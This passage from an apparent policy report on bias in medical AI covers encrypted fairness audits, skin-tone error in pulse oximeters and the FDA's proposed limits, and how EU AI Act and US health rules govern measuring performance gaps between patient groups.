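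| Patient | The outcome of a challenge | The model or other patients' data |

The split numbers can still be used to count the patients in a group. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 100, and women are coded as 1 and men as 0. Three patients, a woman, a man and another woman, pick the random numbers 37, 81 and 5. The regulator receives those numbers, and the developer receives 64, 19 and 96. After wrapping around, the regulator's numbers add up to 23 and the developer's to 79. Together they make 102, which wraps around to 2, the number of women.

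If both organizations already knew which sick patients the model had detected, they could calculate the TPR gap from a few such totals. But they would have to refuse repeated requests, because a second count with one patient left out would reveal that patient's sex.

Patients' attributes stay private only if the developer and regulator follow the protocol and never pool their numbers, since adding a patient's two numbers reveals the attribute. With X-rays, the regulator also sees the images, and a neural network can infer sex or race from them, a problem that did not arise for Kilbertus and colleagues. A medical audit would need an extension they describe, which also hides the non-sensitive data but doubles the amount of computation.

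Kilbertus and colleagues tested the protocol on public datasets about income, bank marketing, credit, reoffending and police stops, not in a health system. Certifying a model took less than a second on a laptop, but the models were linear, and the requirement concerned how often each group received a positive decision. Running a large image network inside such a calculation would take far longer. The researchers expect that a similar approach could cover TPR gaps.

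### The same patients under each method

The table applies each method to the 900 sick patients above. The last column adds a rough 95% margin for sampling error. For the attribute predictor, this margin assumes the error rates are known exactly.

| Method | Information needed besides decisions and diagnoses | What has to be true | Limit on the TPR gap | Limit with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
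| Limit that names no group | Men's share of the sick | The share is correct | 40 points | 46 points |
| Attribute predictor | Predicted sex and two error rates | The error rates hold at this hospital | 8 points | 13 points |
| Asking patients, all answer | 900 answers | The answers are truthful | 4 points | 9 points |
| Asking patients, 90% answer | 810 answers | The answers are truthful | 10 points | 15 points |

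A third party or an encrypted audit would give the same limits as asking patients directly, if the response rate were the same. Instead of trusting the hospital, patients would have to trust the third party or, with an encrypted audit, trust the developer and regulator not to collude.

If one patient in ten declines to answer, asking patients directly gives a slightly looser limit than a good sex predictor does. The predictor's advantage disappears for rare diseases and for attributes that are hard to infer. An encrypted audit could tighten the certificate if the added privacy persuaded more patients to answer. In this example, raising the response rate from 70% to 90% would lower the limit from about 28 points to 15, including sampling error.

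## Pulse oximeters: a regulator sets a permitted gap

A hospital that measures its model's fairness gap still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a numerical limit on the gap for pulse oximeters, sensors that estimate blood oxygen, usually from a fingertip. The device is not AI, but it poses a similar problem because manufacturers can measure skin tone in volunteers before a device goes on sale, while hospitals almost never record the skin tone of the patients who use it.

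The sensor shines red and infrared light through the finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs more of the infrared, and oxygen-poor blood absorbs more of the red. The device compares how much of each is absorbed at different points in the heartbeat and converts the result into a percentage. Skin pigment stays constant during a heartbeat, so its effect should cancel out, but the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024) states that the cancellation appears to be incomplete. One hypothesis is that the pigment melanin changes the mix of wavelengths that reaches the sensor. The same document cites a San Francisco study in which racial differences appeared when blood flow to the finger was weak.

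### Low oxygen that the device misses

In 2020, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood. When the oximeter read 92–96%, which would reassure many doctors, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians.

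These figures are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, not miss rates, so they also depend on how common low oxygen is in each group. If low oxygen was more common among the Black patients, their figure would be higher even if the device were equally accurate for everyone. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because researchers control each volunteer's oxygen level, and some of these studies have also found differences by skin tone.

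Later hospital studies mostly found gaps in the same direction:

- *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covered 1,061 patients. The device missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for white children.
- An intensive-care study of 26,603 patients, summarized in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, found missed low oxygen in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.
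- *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that errors in US veterans' hospitals were also less consistent for Black patients. A blood test that confirmed one reading therefore gave less assurance about the next.

The effect on patients' health is less certain. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions, though some studies suggested that Black patients with undetected low oxygen received worse treatment.

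Some devices may have little or no gap. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, tested 75 healthy volunteers and found an average error of −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for white ones. Both researchers worked for Masimo, which makes the device, and healthy volunteers usually have better blood flow than hospital patients.

The hospital studies had to use race as a stand-in for skin tone, although people of different races can have the same skin tone. Complaints about devices rarely mention either. The FDA searched 12,248 reports of oximeter problems from 2000 to 2023 and found 101 that might concern inaccurate readings. Three of these mentioned that the patient was African American, and three others mentioned skin tone. A regulator could not have detected the gap from these reports alone.

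### The FDA's proposed test

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends a laboratory study in which researchers lower healthy adults' blood oxygen to as little as 70% and compare the device's readings with measurements from blood samples.

The researchers measure skin tone in two ways. They match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades from light to dark. They also use an instrument that records the skin's lightness (L*) and its position on a blue-to-yellow scale (b*), from which they calculate the Individual Typology Angle (ITA):

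ITA = (180/π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

A lower ITA means darker skin. The fifth Monk shade has an ITA of about 50° and the eighth about −55°. The researchers measure ITA both on the forehead and where the sensor sits, because the skin under the sensor may be lighter or darker than the forehead.

At least a quarter of the volunteers must come from each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. At least half of the darkest group must have a forehead ITA of −50° or below, so a manufacturer can't fill it with people who only just qualify. Each group must also be at least 40% male and 40% female.

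The device passes if it meets three criteria:

1. Its overall error is below 3 points. This is the root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily than small ones.
2. The largest difference in average error between any two of the three groups is below 3.5 points when true blood oxygen is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%.
3. The same limits hold for the difference in average error that goes with a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor.

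The table compares the draft with the FDA's existing guidance and the proposal it discussed in 2024.

| | 2013 guidance | 2024 proposal | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 | 24 | 150 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% | At least 25% |
| Pairs of device and blood readings | 200 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Limits on the difference by skin tone | None | 1.5 and 3.5 points | 1.5 and 3.5 points |
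| Evidence that the device meets them | None | The estimate is below the limit | The 95% confidence interval is below the limit |

The change in the last row matters most, because it made the test much stricter while the permitted gap stayed the same. Suppose the average errors of people with the same skin tone have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A device with a true gap of exactly 1.5 points would pass the 2024 version of that comparison about half the time, but the 2025 version at most one time in 40. With 50 volunteers per group, a device would need a true gap of about 0.7 points or less to have an 80% chance of passing the 2025 version.

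The draft is not binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach. It doesn't cover oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA generally does not review. For devices already on the market, Undark (2025) reports that the FDA intends to review new skin-tone data within 30 days and proposes to publish a list of the devices whose data it has reviewed.

The FDA had not finalized the guidance by October 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeter guidance only as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the FDA will publish it if resources permit.

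Until then the 2013 guidance applies, and it is not binding either. A Johns Hopkins study, described in Sleep Review, examined the summaries published when the FDA clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Some manufacturers may have tested for differences without saying so in the summary, but doctors choosing a device could not tell.

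### What a gap of 1.5 points can do

A 1.5-point difference in average error can greatly change how often the device misses low oxygen. Suppose a device's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points for everyone. Its readings are right on average for light skin, but for dark skin they are too high on average by just under the permitted amount.

| True oxygen level | Misleading reading | Chance with light skin | Chance with dark skin |
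|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 92% or more | 0.6% | 4% |
| 85% | 88% or more | 7% | 60% |

The second row could determine whether a patient with chronic lung disease gets oxygen at home, since a reading below 88% is one of the criteria. A device with gaps this large would almost certainly fail the 2025 test. But a device with a gap of 0.7 points would usually pass, and the chance in the first row would still be more than twice as high for patients with dark skin as for those with light skin. Similarly, in the study of hospitalized children, average error differed by only 0.8 points between Black and white children, but the odds of missed low oxygen were about twice as high for Black children after adjustment for other factors.

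The draft also sets no separate limit on how much errors vary within each group. Suppose another device is right on average for everyone, but its errors have a standard deviation of 4 points for the darkest quarter of volunteers and 1.5 points for the rest. Its overall error would be 2.4 points, so it could meet all three criteria. If a patient's true level were 87%, the device would read 92% or more about one time in ten for someone in the darkest group, and less than one time in 2,000 for anyone else. Hospital data suggest that such differences exist. The 2023 review cites a study of 151,070 pairs of device and blood readings taken during surgery, in which the standard deviation was 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for white patients.

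### How the FDA chose the limits

In November 2022, an outside panel consulted by the FDA concluded that oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this put those patients at greater risk. The panel asked for a standard way to measure skin tone and for better accuracy overall. The FDA published a discussion paper for public comment a year later, and the panel debated it in February 2024.

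According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024), one FDA official explained the limits by citing clinical relevance and the constraints of current technology, and said staff had modelled the numbers on laboratory data from oximeters that performed well. A statistician added that the limits reflected what a study of 24 people could detect. The limits therefore came largely from what good devices could achieve and what a small study could show. The minutes include no calculation of how many patients a 1.5-point gap would harm.

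The statistical reason weakened when the FDA raised the number of volunteers to 150. The larger study could have supported a tighter limit, but the FDA used it to demand stronger proof that devices meet the old one. The technological reason may not last either. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, has since announced FDA clearance for a processor that it says gives more consistent readings across skin tones.

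Several people at the 2024 meeting thought the proposal was too loose. Naresh Punjabi, a lung specialist on the panel, objected that doctors diagnose sleep-disordered breathing partly from 3-point drops in oxygen, which are smaller than the 3.5-point gap the FDA would permit. Other panel members doubted that 24 volunteers were enough. Masimo's Steven Barker wanted the limit on overall error cut from 3 points to 2, which could also favour Masimo over makers of less accurate devices. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that devices with unreasonable errors should be recalled.

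Others were wary of strict limits. Julian Goldman, an anesthesiologist on the panel, warned that they could make cheap oximeters scarce in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a serious objection, because a patient with no oximeter may be worse off than one with a biased device. Medtronic's representative wanted more research before the FDA set any threshold. After the 2025 draft, the industry group AdvaMed complained that the FDA had increased testing demands without sufficient rationale, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

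The panel took no vote, but the FDA's *24 Hour Summary Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) records "general agreement" with the proposed definition of equal performance. Ben Saville, a statistician on the panel, asked what would happen to a device that was accurate overall but failed the skin-tone test. The question remained open; the FDA's Malvina Eydelman asked the panel for recommendations and stressed clear labelling.

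### What a test for a diagnostic model could copy

A regulator could set the same kind of limit for a diagnostic model, requiring the manufacturer to show, at a stated confidence level, that the gap is no larger than permitted. A manufacturer with too little data would then fail, instead of passing because nobody had found a significant difference. The limit should apply directly to the gap in true positive rate (TPR), because average error can be similar across groups even when the model misses disease much more often in one of them.

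The regulator could also specify who takes part in the test. In an FDA-supported study of hospital patients in San Francisco, few of the first 480 or so participants had the darkest skin tones, so testing whoever was available would provide little information about patients with those skin tones. For a pneumonia model, the rule might require 490 patients with confirmed pneumonia from each group, which is enough to certify a limit of 8 points if the measured gap is 3, by the earlier calculation for audit samples. The manufacturer would need participants' attributes only for the test, and hospitals could use the model without recording their patients' attributes.

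Other parts of the oximeter test are harder to copy. Researchers can lower a volunteer's oxygen and take 20 pairs of readings across the whole range, but for pneumonia they would have to find patients who already have it, and each would usually provide only one hit or miss. The diagnosis used as the reference would also be less reliable than a blood measurement. No instrument measures race or gender presentation, so the test would rely on participants' own reports.

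The biggest difference is that a test result for an oximeter applies more widely than one for a diagnostic model. Melanin absorbs light the same way in every hospital, so a laboratory study can reveal a problem that patients will face anywhere. A diagnostic model's gap can change with the scanner or the patients, as it did between Stanford and Boston, so the regulator would need tests at several hospitals and some way to check the model after it moves to a new one.

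Even for oximeters, the laboratory result may not hold for very ill patients. These patients often have weak blood flow, while laboratories may warm volunteers' hands to improve blood flow. When a panel member asked about this in 2024, the FDA replied that it was still reviewing studies of how blood flow and skin tone interact. A device could pass the proposed test and still have a wider gap in intensive care, where a missed drop in oxygen can be most dangerous.

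## The European AI Act: when developers may collect protected attributes

A test like the FDA's works only if manufacturers may record participants' skin tone, sex or race. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on race, health and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives developers and hospitals a legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias.

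### The duty to look for bias

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside body's approval before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of those laws and requires such approval for most diagnostic software, so a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays would normally be high-risk.

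Article 10(2)(f) requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Both duties concern the data, not the finished model's gap in true positive rate (TPR). But developers must also report, in their technical documentation, the system's accuracy for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

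For medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, introduced the delay. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators postponed the duties because they considered technical standards and national authorities not ready.

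Devices already on sale by August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, and selling a single unit before then exempts later units of the same model. A developer that launches an X-ray model in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without examining its data under Article 10. Nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, warn in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that such exemptions encourage companies to rush products to market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline that may apply to some public hospitals.

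### Which attributes count as sensitive

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists the GDPR's "special categories" of data: health, genetic data, race and ethnicity, sex life and sexual orientation, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone.

Sex and age are not on the list, so a European developer cannot cite this prohibition as a reason not to check whether a model misses pneumonia more often in women than in men. The X-rays and diagnoses are health data, so the developer needs a legal basis for using them, but it would need one to build the model even without this check.

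Inferred race probably counts as sensitive too. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, which a state commission then published online. The EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing the names of their spouses or partners amounted to processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce sexual orientation from them. By the same reasoning, a surname and address would not be sensitive in a hospital's billing system but could become so once the hospital used them to estimate race.

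In a case about Meta, C-252/21 (2023), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. It would therefore cover even a poor predictor. Neither case concerned a bias audit, so how the rulings apply to one is not settled.

| Data | Use in the earlier cases | Sensitive under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | Comparing X-ray models across groups | No |
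| Race, as stated by the patient | Audit samples | Yes |
| Race, inferred from an X-ray or from surname and address | Calibration certificate, health plans' reports | Probably |
| Variants of CYP2C9 and VKORC1 | Proxy for race in warfarin dosing | Yes, as genetic data |
| Skin tone | Oximeter tests | Not listed, but it may reveal racial origin |
| A group's share of all sick patients | Limit that names no group | No, because it describes no individual |

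Race predictors face another obstacle because the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, though it allows the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Its definition of biometric data is broad enough that it might include X-rays. Labelling a test set to look for bias would probably fit the exception. The recalibrated risk score for pleural effusion would be much harder to defend, because it needs a race prediction for every new patient.

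### What Article 4a permits

Until July 2026, Article 10(5) allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to counter bias. Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as to developers and users of other AI. A hospital can now use sensitive data to check a purchased model for bias on its own patients. This matters because a model that was fair in Boston was often less fair elsewhere.

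Hospitals may run such checks, but Article 4a expressly does not oblige them to. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and they can already use Article 4a to prepare.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which limits both whether an organisation may use the data and how much it may use. A developer could much more easily justify asking roughly 490 sick patients per group for their race, as in the earlier audit example, than recording the race of every patient in a collection of 200,000 X-rays.

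The organisation also cannot use sensitive data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively. Synthetic X-rays are unlikely to be enough. They can show how a model performs on Black patients only if they reproduce the relevant features of those patients' images, and checking that requires real images from patients whose race is known. A developer might instead test its model on the Boston and Stanford collections, if these count as anonymised under EU law. But a hospital in Europe could object that results from US patients may not hold for its own patients.

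The organisation must set technical limits on reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security and measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It must also control and document access so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.

The ban on sharing is the hardest condition to reconcile with the methods in the earlier cases. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". In the chest X-ray method of Bharti and colleagues, a designer gives the developer an attribute predictor and two error rates. This would probably be allowed, because the predictor and error rates are not records of anyone's race. But a hospital that collected patients' race under Article 4a apparently could not pass the records to the model's developer. The condition may also obstruct third-party audits.

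The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It could presumably keep summaries that do not identify anyone, such as each group's TPR. But if the hospital later bought a new scanner, it would have to collect patients' race again to find out whether the gap between groups had changed.

Finally, the organisation must record why it needed sensitive data and why other data could not achieve the same purpose. The GDPR's other rules still apply.

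A hospital can avoid relying on Article 4a by asking patients for explicit consent, a separate exception under the GDPR. If some patients declined, the hospital could only certify a looser limit, as in the earlier audit example.

### Objections from data protection authorities and civil society

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In January 2026, they adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, which assesses the European Commission's draft of Article 4a. They supported the wider permission in principle because undetected bias may pose a risk to the people whose data an AI system later processes, and even to society as a whole.

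The EDPB and EDPS objected mainly that the draft weakened the test for high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Legislators restored the stricter test and applied it to everyone who uses the permission. The two bodies also wanted to limit the permission for other AI systems to sufficiently serious cases. The final text covers only bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They also warned that the draft left it unclear whether the new users of the permission had a duty to look for bias. The final text states that these users have no such duty.

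The civil society groups in EDRi's paper remained opposed. They fear that Article 4a will make the use of sensitive data routine in AI development instead of exceptional. They also argue that pseudonymisation gives weak protection, because advanced AI tools can identify the people in a dataset. This worry is reasonable for medical records, which contain a lot of detail about each patient. Their concern about weak oversight of systems outside the high-risk class matters less here, since most diagnostic models are high-risk.

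### Whether a certificate makes collecting race unnecessary

A patient who objects to the collection of race data could cite a fairness certificate as evidence that the developer doesn't need the data. If a model misses 1% of pneumonia cases, its miss rate is at most 5% for any group that makes up a fifth of the patients with pneumonia. The developer can prove this without knowing anyone's race. If a gap of 5 percentage points is acceptable, it is hard to argue that collecting race data is strictly necessary.

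A certificate based on a race predictor supports this argument less well. Inferred race is probably sensitive data too, so the developer would only replace accurate sensitive data with inaccurate sensitive data. Measuring the predictor's error rates also requires a set of patients whose race has been recorded.

A developer could use a loose certificate to argue the opposite. In the CheXpert study of calibration, Black patients' average error could still have been 54 points after perfect recalibration on the predicted groups. A limit that wide is evidence that bias cannot be detected effectively with the other data. The developer could add that Kallus and colleagues proved that, without a further assumption, more data of the same kind would not generally identify the gap. This would be a much more specific reason to record race than a general wish for better data.

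But a limit can also be loose because the developer chose a poor predictor or a crude formula. A developer that wanted race data for other reasons could deliberately use a weak method, so a data protection authority should ask whether a better method would give a useful limit from the same data.

In the earlier cases, the argument for collecting race is usually the stronger one. The X-ray limits tight enough to be useful mostly concerned sex, which a developer can record without Article 4a. The limits for smaller racial groups were so loose that they ruled out little or nothing.

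Some cases will be less clear. If a certificate shows that the gap is at most 8 points, collecting race is unnecessary when a gap of 10 points is acceptable, but may be necessary when the largest acceptable gap is 5. An authority therefore cannot fully apply the strict necessity test without deciding how large a gap is acceptable.

### No acceptable gap in the Act or its standards

The AI Act sets no maximum gap between groups and does not mention proofs that a gap stays below a given limit. The certificates it refers to are approvals that outside assessors issue for whole products. A developer could include a fairness certificate in its technical documentation, but no rule specifies how much weight the assessor should give it. National bodies that enforce discrimination law could also see the certificate, because the amended Act lets them request such documents through the market regulator.

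Technical standards could fill the gap. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as "harmonised", companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But the draft standard on risk management requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Greek standards body. One developer could therefore choose a limit of 3 points and another a limit of 10, whereas the FDA's draft proposes the same limits for every oximeter.

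A separate standard on managing bias was still a draft in November 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN summarises it as providing concepts, measures and requirements, but mentions no permitted gap between groups. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted" according to the developer's and user's own specification of the system, which again leaves much of the judgement to them. *Standardised bias?* questions whether standard-setting can feasibly or legitimately settle such matters. A technical committee can define how to measure a gap, but it has no obvious authority to decide how many more missed diagnoses one group should accept.

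The duties may change before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already gives equivalent protection. A larger change could come from the Commission's proposal to revise device law, which the European Parliament (2025) summarises as an effort to reduce burdens on manufacturers. The proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI and move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly. Those articles do not include Article 10 or, on a literal reading, Article 4a.

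Some members of the European Parliament had already tried to make this move through the July 2026 amendment. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that medical devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Legislators moved only machinery, and the industry association MedTech Europe then focused on the revision of device law. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament will vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the move becomes law and device law provides no replacements, developers of medical AI could no longer have the Act's duty to look for racial bias or its permission to collect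 data on race for that purpose.

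## United States health rules: what must be shown about subgroup performance

The most specific US rule on bias in medical AI applies to the hospitals, clinics and insurers that use it, whereas the AI Act places most of its duties on developers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), a regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), applies this prohibition to the tools that guide patients' care.

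### Three duties for hospitals

Section 92.210 of the regulation covers any "patient care decision support tool", meaning anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a neural network. It contains:

1. A general prohibition. The hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
2. A duty to identify. The hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools have "input variables or factors that measure" race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
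3. A duty to mitigate. For each tool it identifies, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The duties to identify and mitigate have applied since 1 May 2025. HHS investigates complaints case by case, and a hospital that breaks the rules can ultimately lose its federal funding. To judge whether a hospital made reasonable efforts to identify tools, HHS may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools.

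HHS does not prescribe how to mitigate the risk, and it accepts that hospitals cannot always eliminate bias. One of its examples is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and adjusts the result if the patient is Black. Because of the adjustment, Black patients had to have more advanced kidney failure than other patients to qualify for the same care. A hospital could comply by switching to the version without the adjustment.

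In explaining section 92.210, HHS does not set a maximum permitted gap in true positive rate (TPR) or any other measure. It also does not address whether an unintended gap alone counts as discrimination.

### When a model never receives the patient's race

An X-ray classifier that receives only the image has no input that measures race or sex. The hospital therefore has no duty to identify the classifier, and so no duty to mitigate. The general prohibition still applies, so a hospital could break the law by using a model it had no specific duty to examine.

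HHS deliberately limited the duty because race and the other traits have so many indirect measures. It says covered entities (the organisations bound by section 1557) "are not required to identify all patient care decision support tools" that use such measures. HHS adds that using these measures to discriminate remains illegal, and that hospitals should be careful with tools known to use them.

A hospital also cannot safely ignore published evidence. If it knows or should know that a tool could lead to discrimination, HHS expects it to consult public sources, such as medical journals, professional associations and news reports, or to ask the developer. HHS gives studies of pulse oximeters as an example, although an oximeter has no input that measures race either. By the same reasoning, the published studies of chest X-ray models could put a hospital on notice that its own model may miss disease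 more often in some groups.

The table applies a literal reading of the duty to identify to several kinds of tool.

| Tool | Relevant input | Does the duty to identify cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer model with race | Race | Yes |
| Risk score that uses age but not race | Age | Yes |
| X-ray classifier | The image only | No |
| X-ray risk score recalibrated on proxy groups | Predicted sex and race | Unclear, because a prediction may count as an indirect measure |
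| Pulse oximeter | Light absorbed by the finger | No |

The second row matters because HHS expects many tools to use age. If a tool does, the duty to mitigate, read literally, covers any discrimination that results from the tool, including by race. But HHS says the effort required may depend on the input. It regards race as an input as "highly suspect", while for age a hospital may only need to show that medical evidence supports using it. The duty to identify is therefore weakest for models that receive only images, such as the chest X-ray classifiers in the earlier cases.

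The duty also gives hospitals a reason to prefer models without race. Removing race improved the kidney equation, but it does not improve every model. In the colorectal cancer study by Khor and colleagues, leaving race out made predictions for Black patients less well calibrated. A developer that recalibrates an X-ray model with predicted race may also subject it to duties that do not apply to the uncorrected model. HHS allows tools that address health disparities, provided their use is not itself discriminatory, but a hospital that wants to avoid an investigation may still find it simpler to buy the uncorrected model.

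### What the 2025 court ruling changed

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only to the extent that they treated discrimination based on gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lists the provisions affected. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the notice confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

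HHS can therefore still investigate whether a model misses more disease in women than in men, or in Black patients than in white ones. It probably cannot use section 92.210 to challenge a gap between transgender patients and others, because the court also declared that HHS exceeded its authority by reading the law to cover gender identity.

### The end of the 31 disclosures

A hospital can identify a tool's inputs only if someone tells it what they are. When HHS wrote section 92.210, it expected another federal rule to help. ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification program for electronic health record software, had just introduced what its *HTI-1 Final Rule* calls the first requirements of their kind on algorithm transparency.

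Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion piece by a company founder, adds fairness testing and validation on outside data to the list. A hospital could use this information to find out whether a tool relied on race or sex.

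The disclosure requirements applied only to tools that came with certified software, so a hospital that bought an X-ray classifier directly from its maker could not rely on them. They also did not require a tool to reach any particular level of fairness.

In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to remove 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the AI disclosures. The final rule, published on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. But it still abolishes the 31 AI disclosures and a requirement that developers manage their tools' risks. According to Nonalgorithmic, both end on 28 December 2026.

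ONC gave four reasons in its proposal, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputed all of them in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026).

ONC mainly argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the disclosures. It found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. Bonta replied that health providers had told his office they needed such information. He also cited a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey may overstate demand because the respondents were members of the coalition, which promotes its own version of these labels.

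ONC also said that the expected benefits had not appeared, but this is weak evidence because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish it. ONC's other two arguments were that competitors outside the certification program did not face the requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation. Bonta answered that ONC should not lower its standards to match the least regulated companies, and that hospitals adopt AI more readily when they can trust it.

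Bonta's best evidence came from an inquiry his office began in 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and generally knew little about how the vendors had built them. Some reported removing race from the data, but none of these reported checking whether this affected bias. Bonta pointed to a tool that used past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs tended to be lower because they had less access to care.

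The inquiry also weakens ONC's point about busy clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters on the proposal said that it is hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams who actually read the disclosures. A purchasing team can reject a biased model even if no doctor reads its disclosures.

In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the nondiscrimination regulation, section 92.210. But in 2024 HHS had written that the disclosures would "work in tandem" with that section, by showing hospitals which tools used race or sex. ONC is therefore relying on a regulation that itself depended partly on the disclosures. Bonta had warned of this in his letter, arguing that hospitals would find it much harder to comply with section 1557.

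### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The FDA reviews diagnostic X-ray software as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI devices report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The draft is not binding and, unlike the FDA's draft guidance for oximeters, proposes no limit on the performance gap between groups.

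The public can rarely see whether a manufacturer has done this. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI devices, according to The Regulatory Review. The most common route is 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A summary of the evidence then becomes public, but the same article cites a 2025 analysis that found most summaries for AI devices lacked details of the study design, the sample size and the patients' demographics.

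Most of these summaries probably contain no results by group, since a summary that does not describe the patients can hardly report them. Manufacturers may have given the FDA results that the summaries omit, but a hospital choosing between products cannot know whether they did. Published research does not supply the missing results either, because few of the validation studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed reported results by group.

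The FDA also does not review every tool that ONC's disclosures covered. Many of the predictive tools in health record software are not legally medical devices, so the nondiscrimination regulation will be their only federal protection against bias. HHS warned in 2024 that "real world post-market deployment" can introduce bias even in devices that the FDA has reviewed. The X-ray models that were fair at one hospital and unfair at another show how this can happen.

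### What a certificate would be worth

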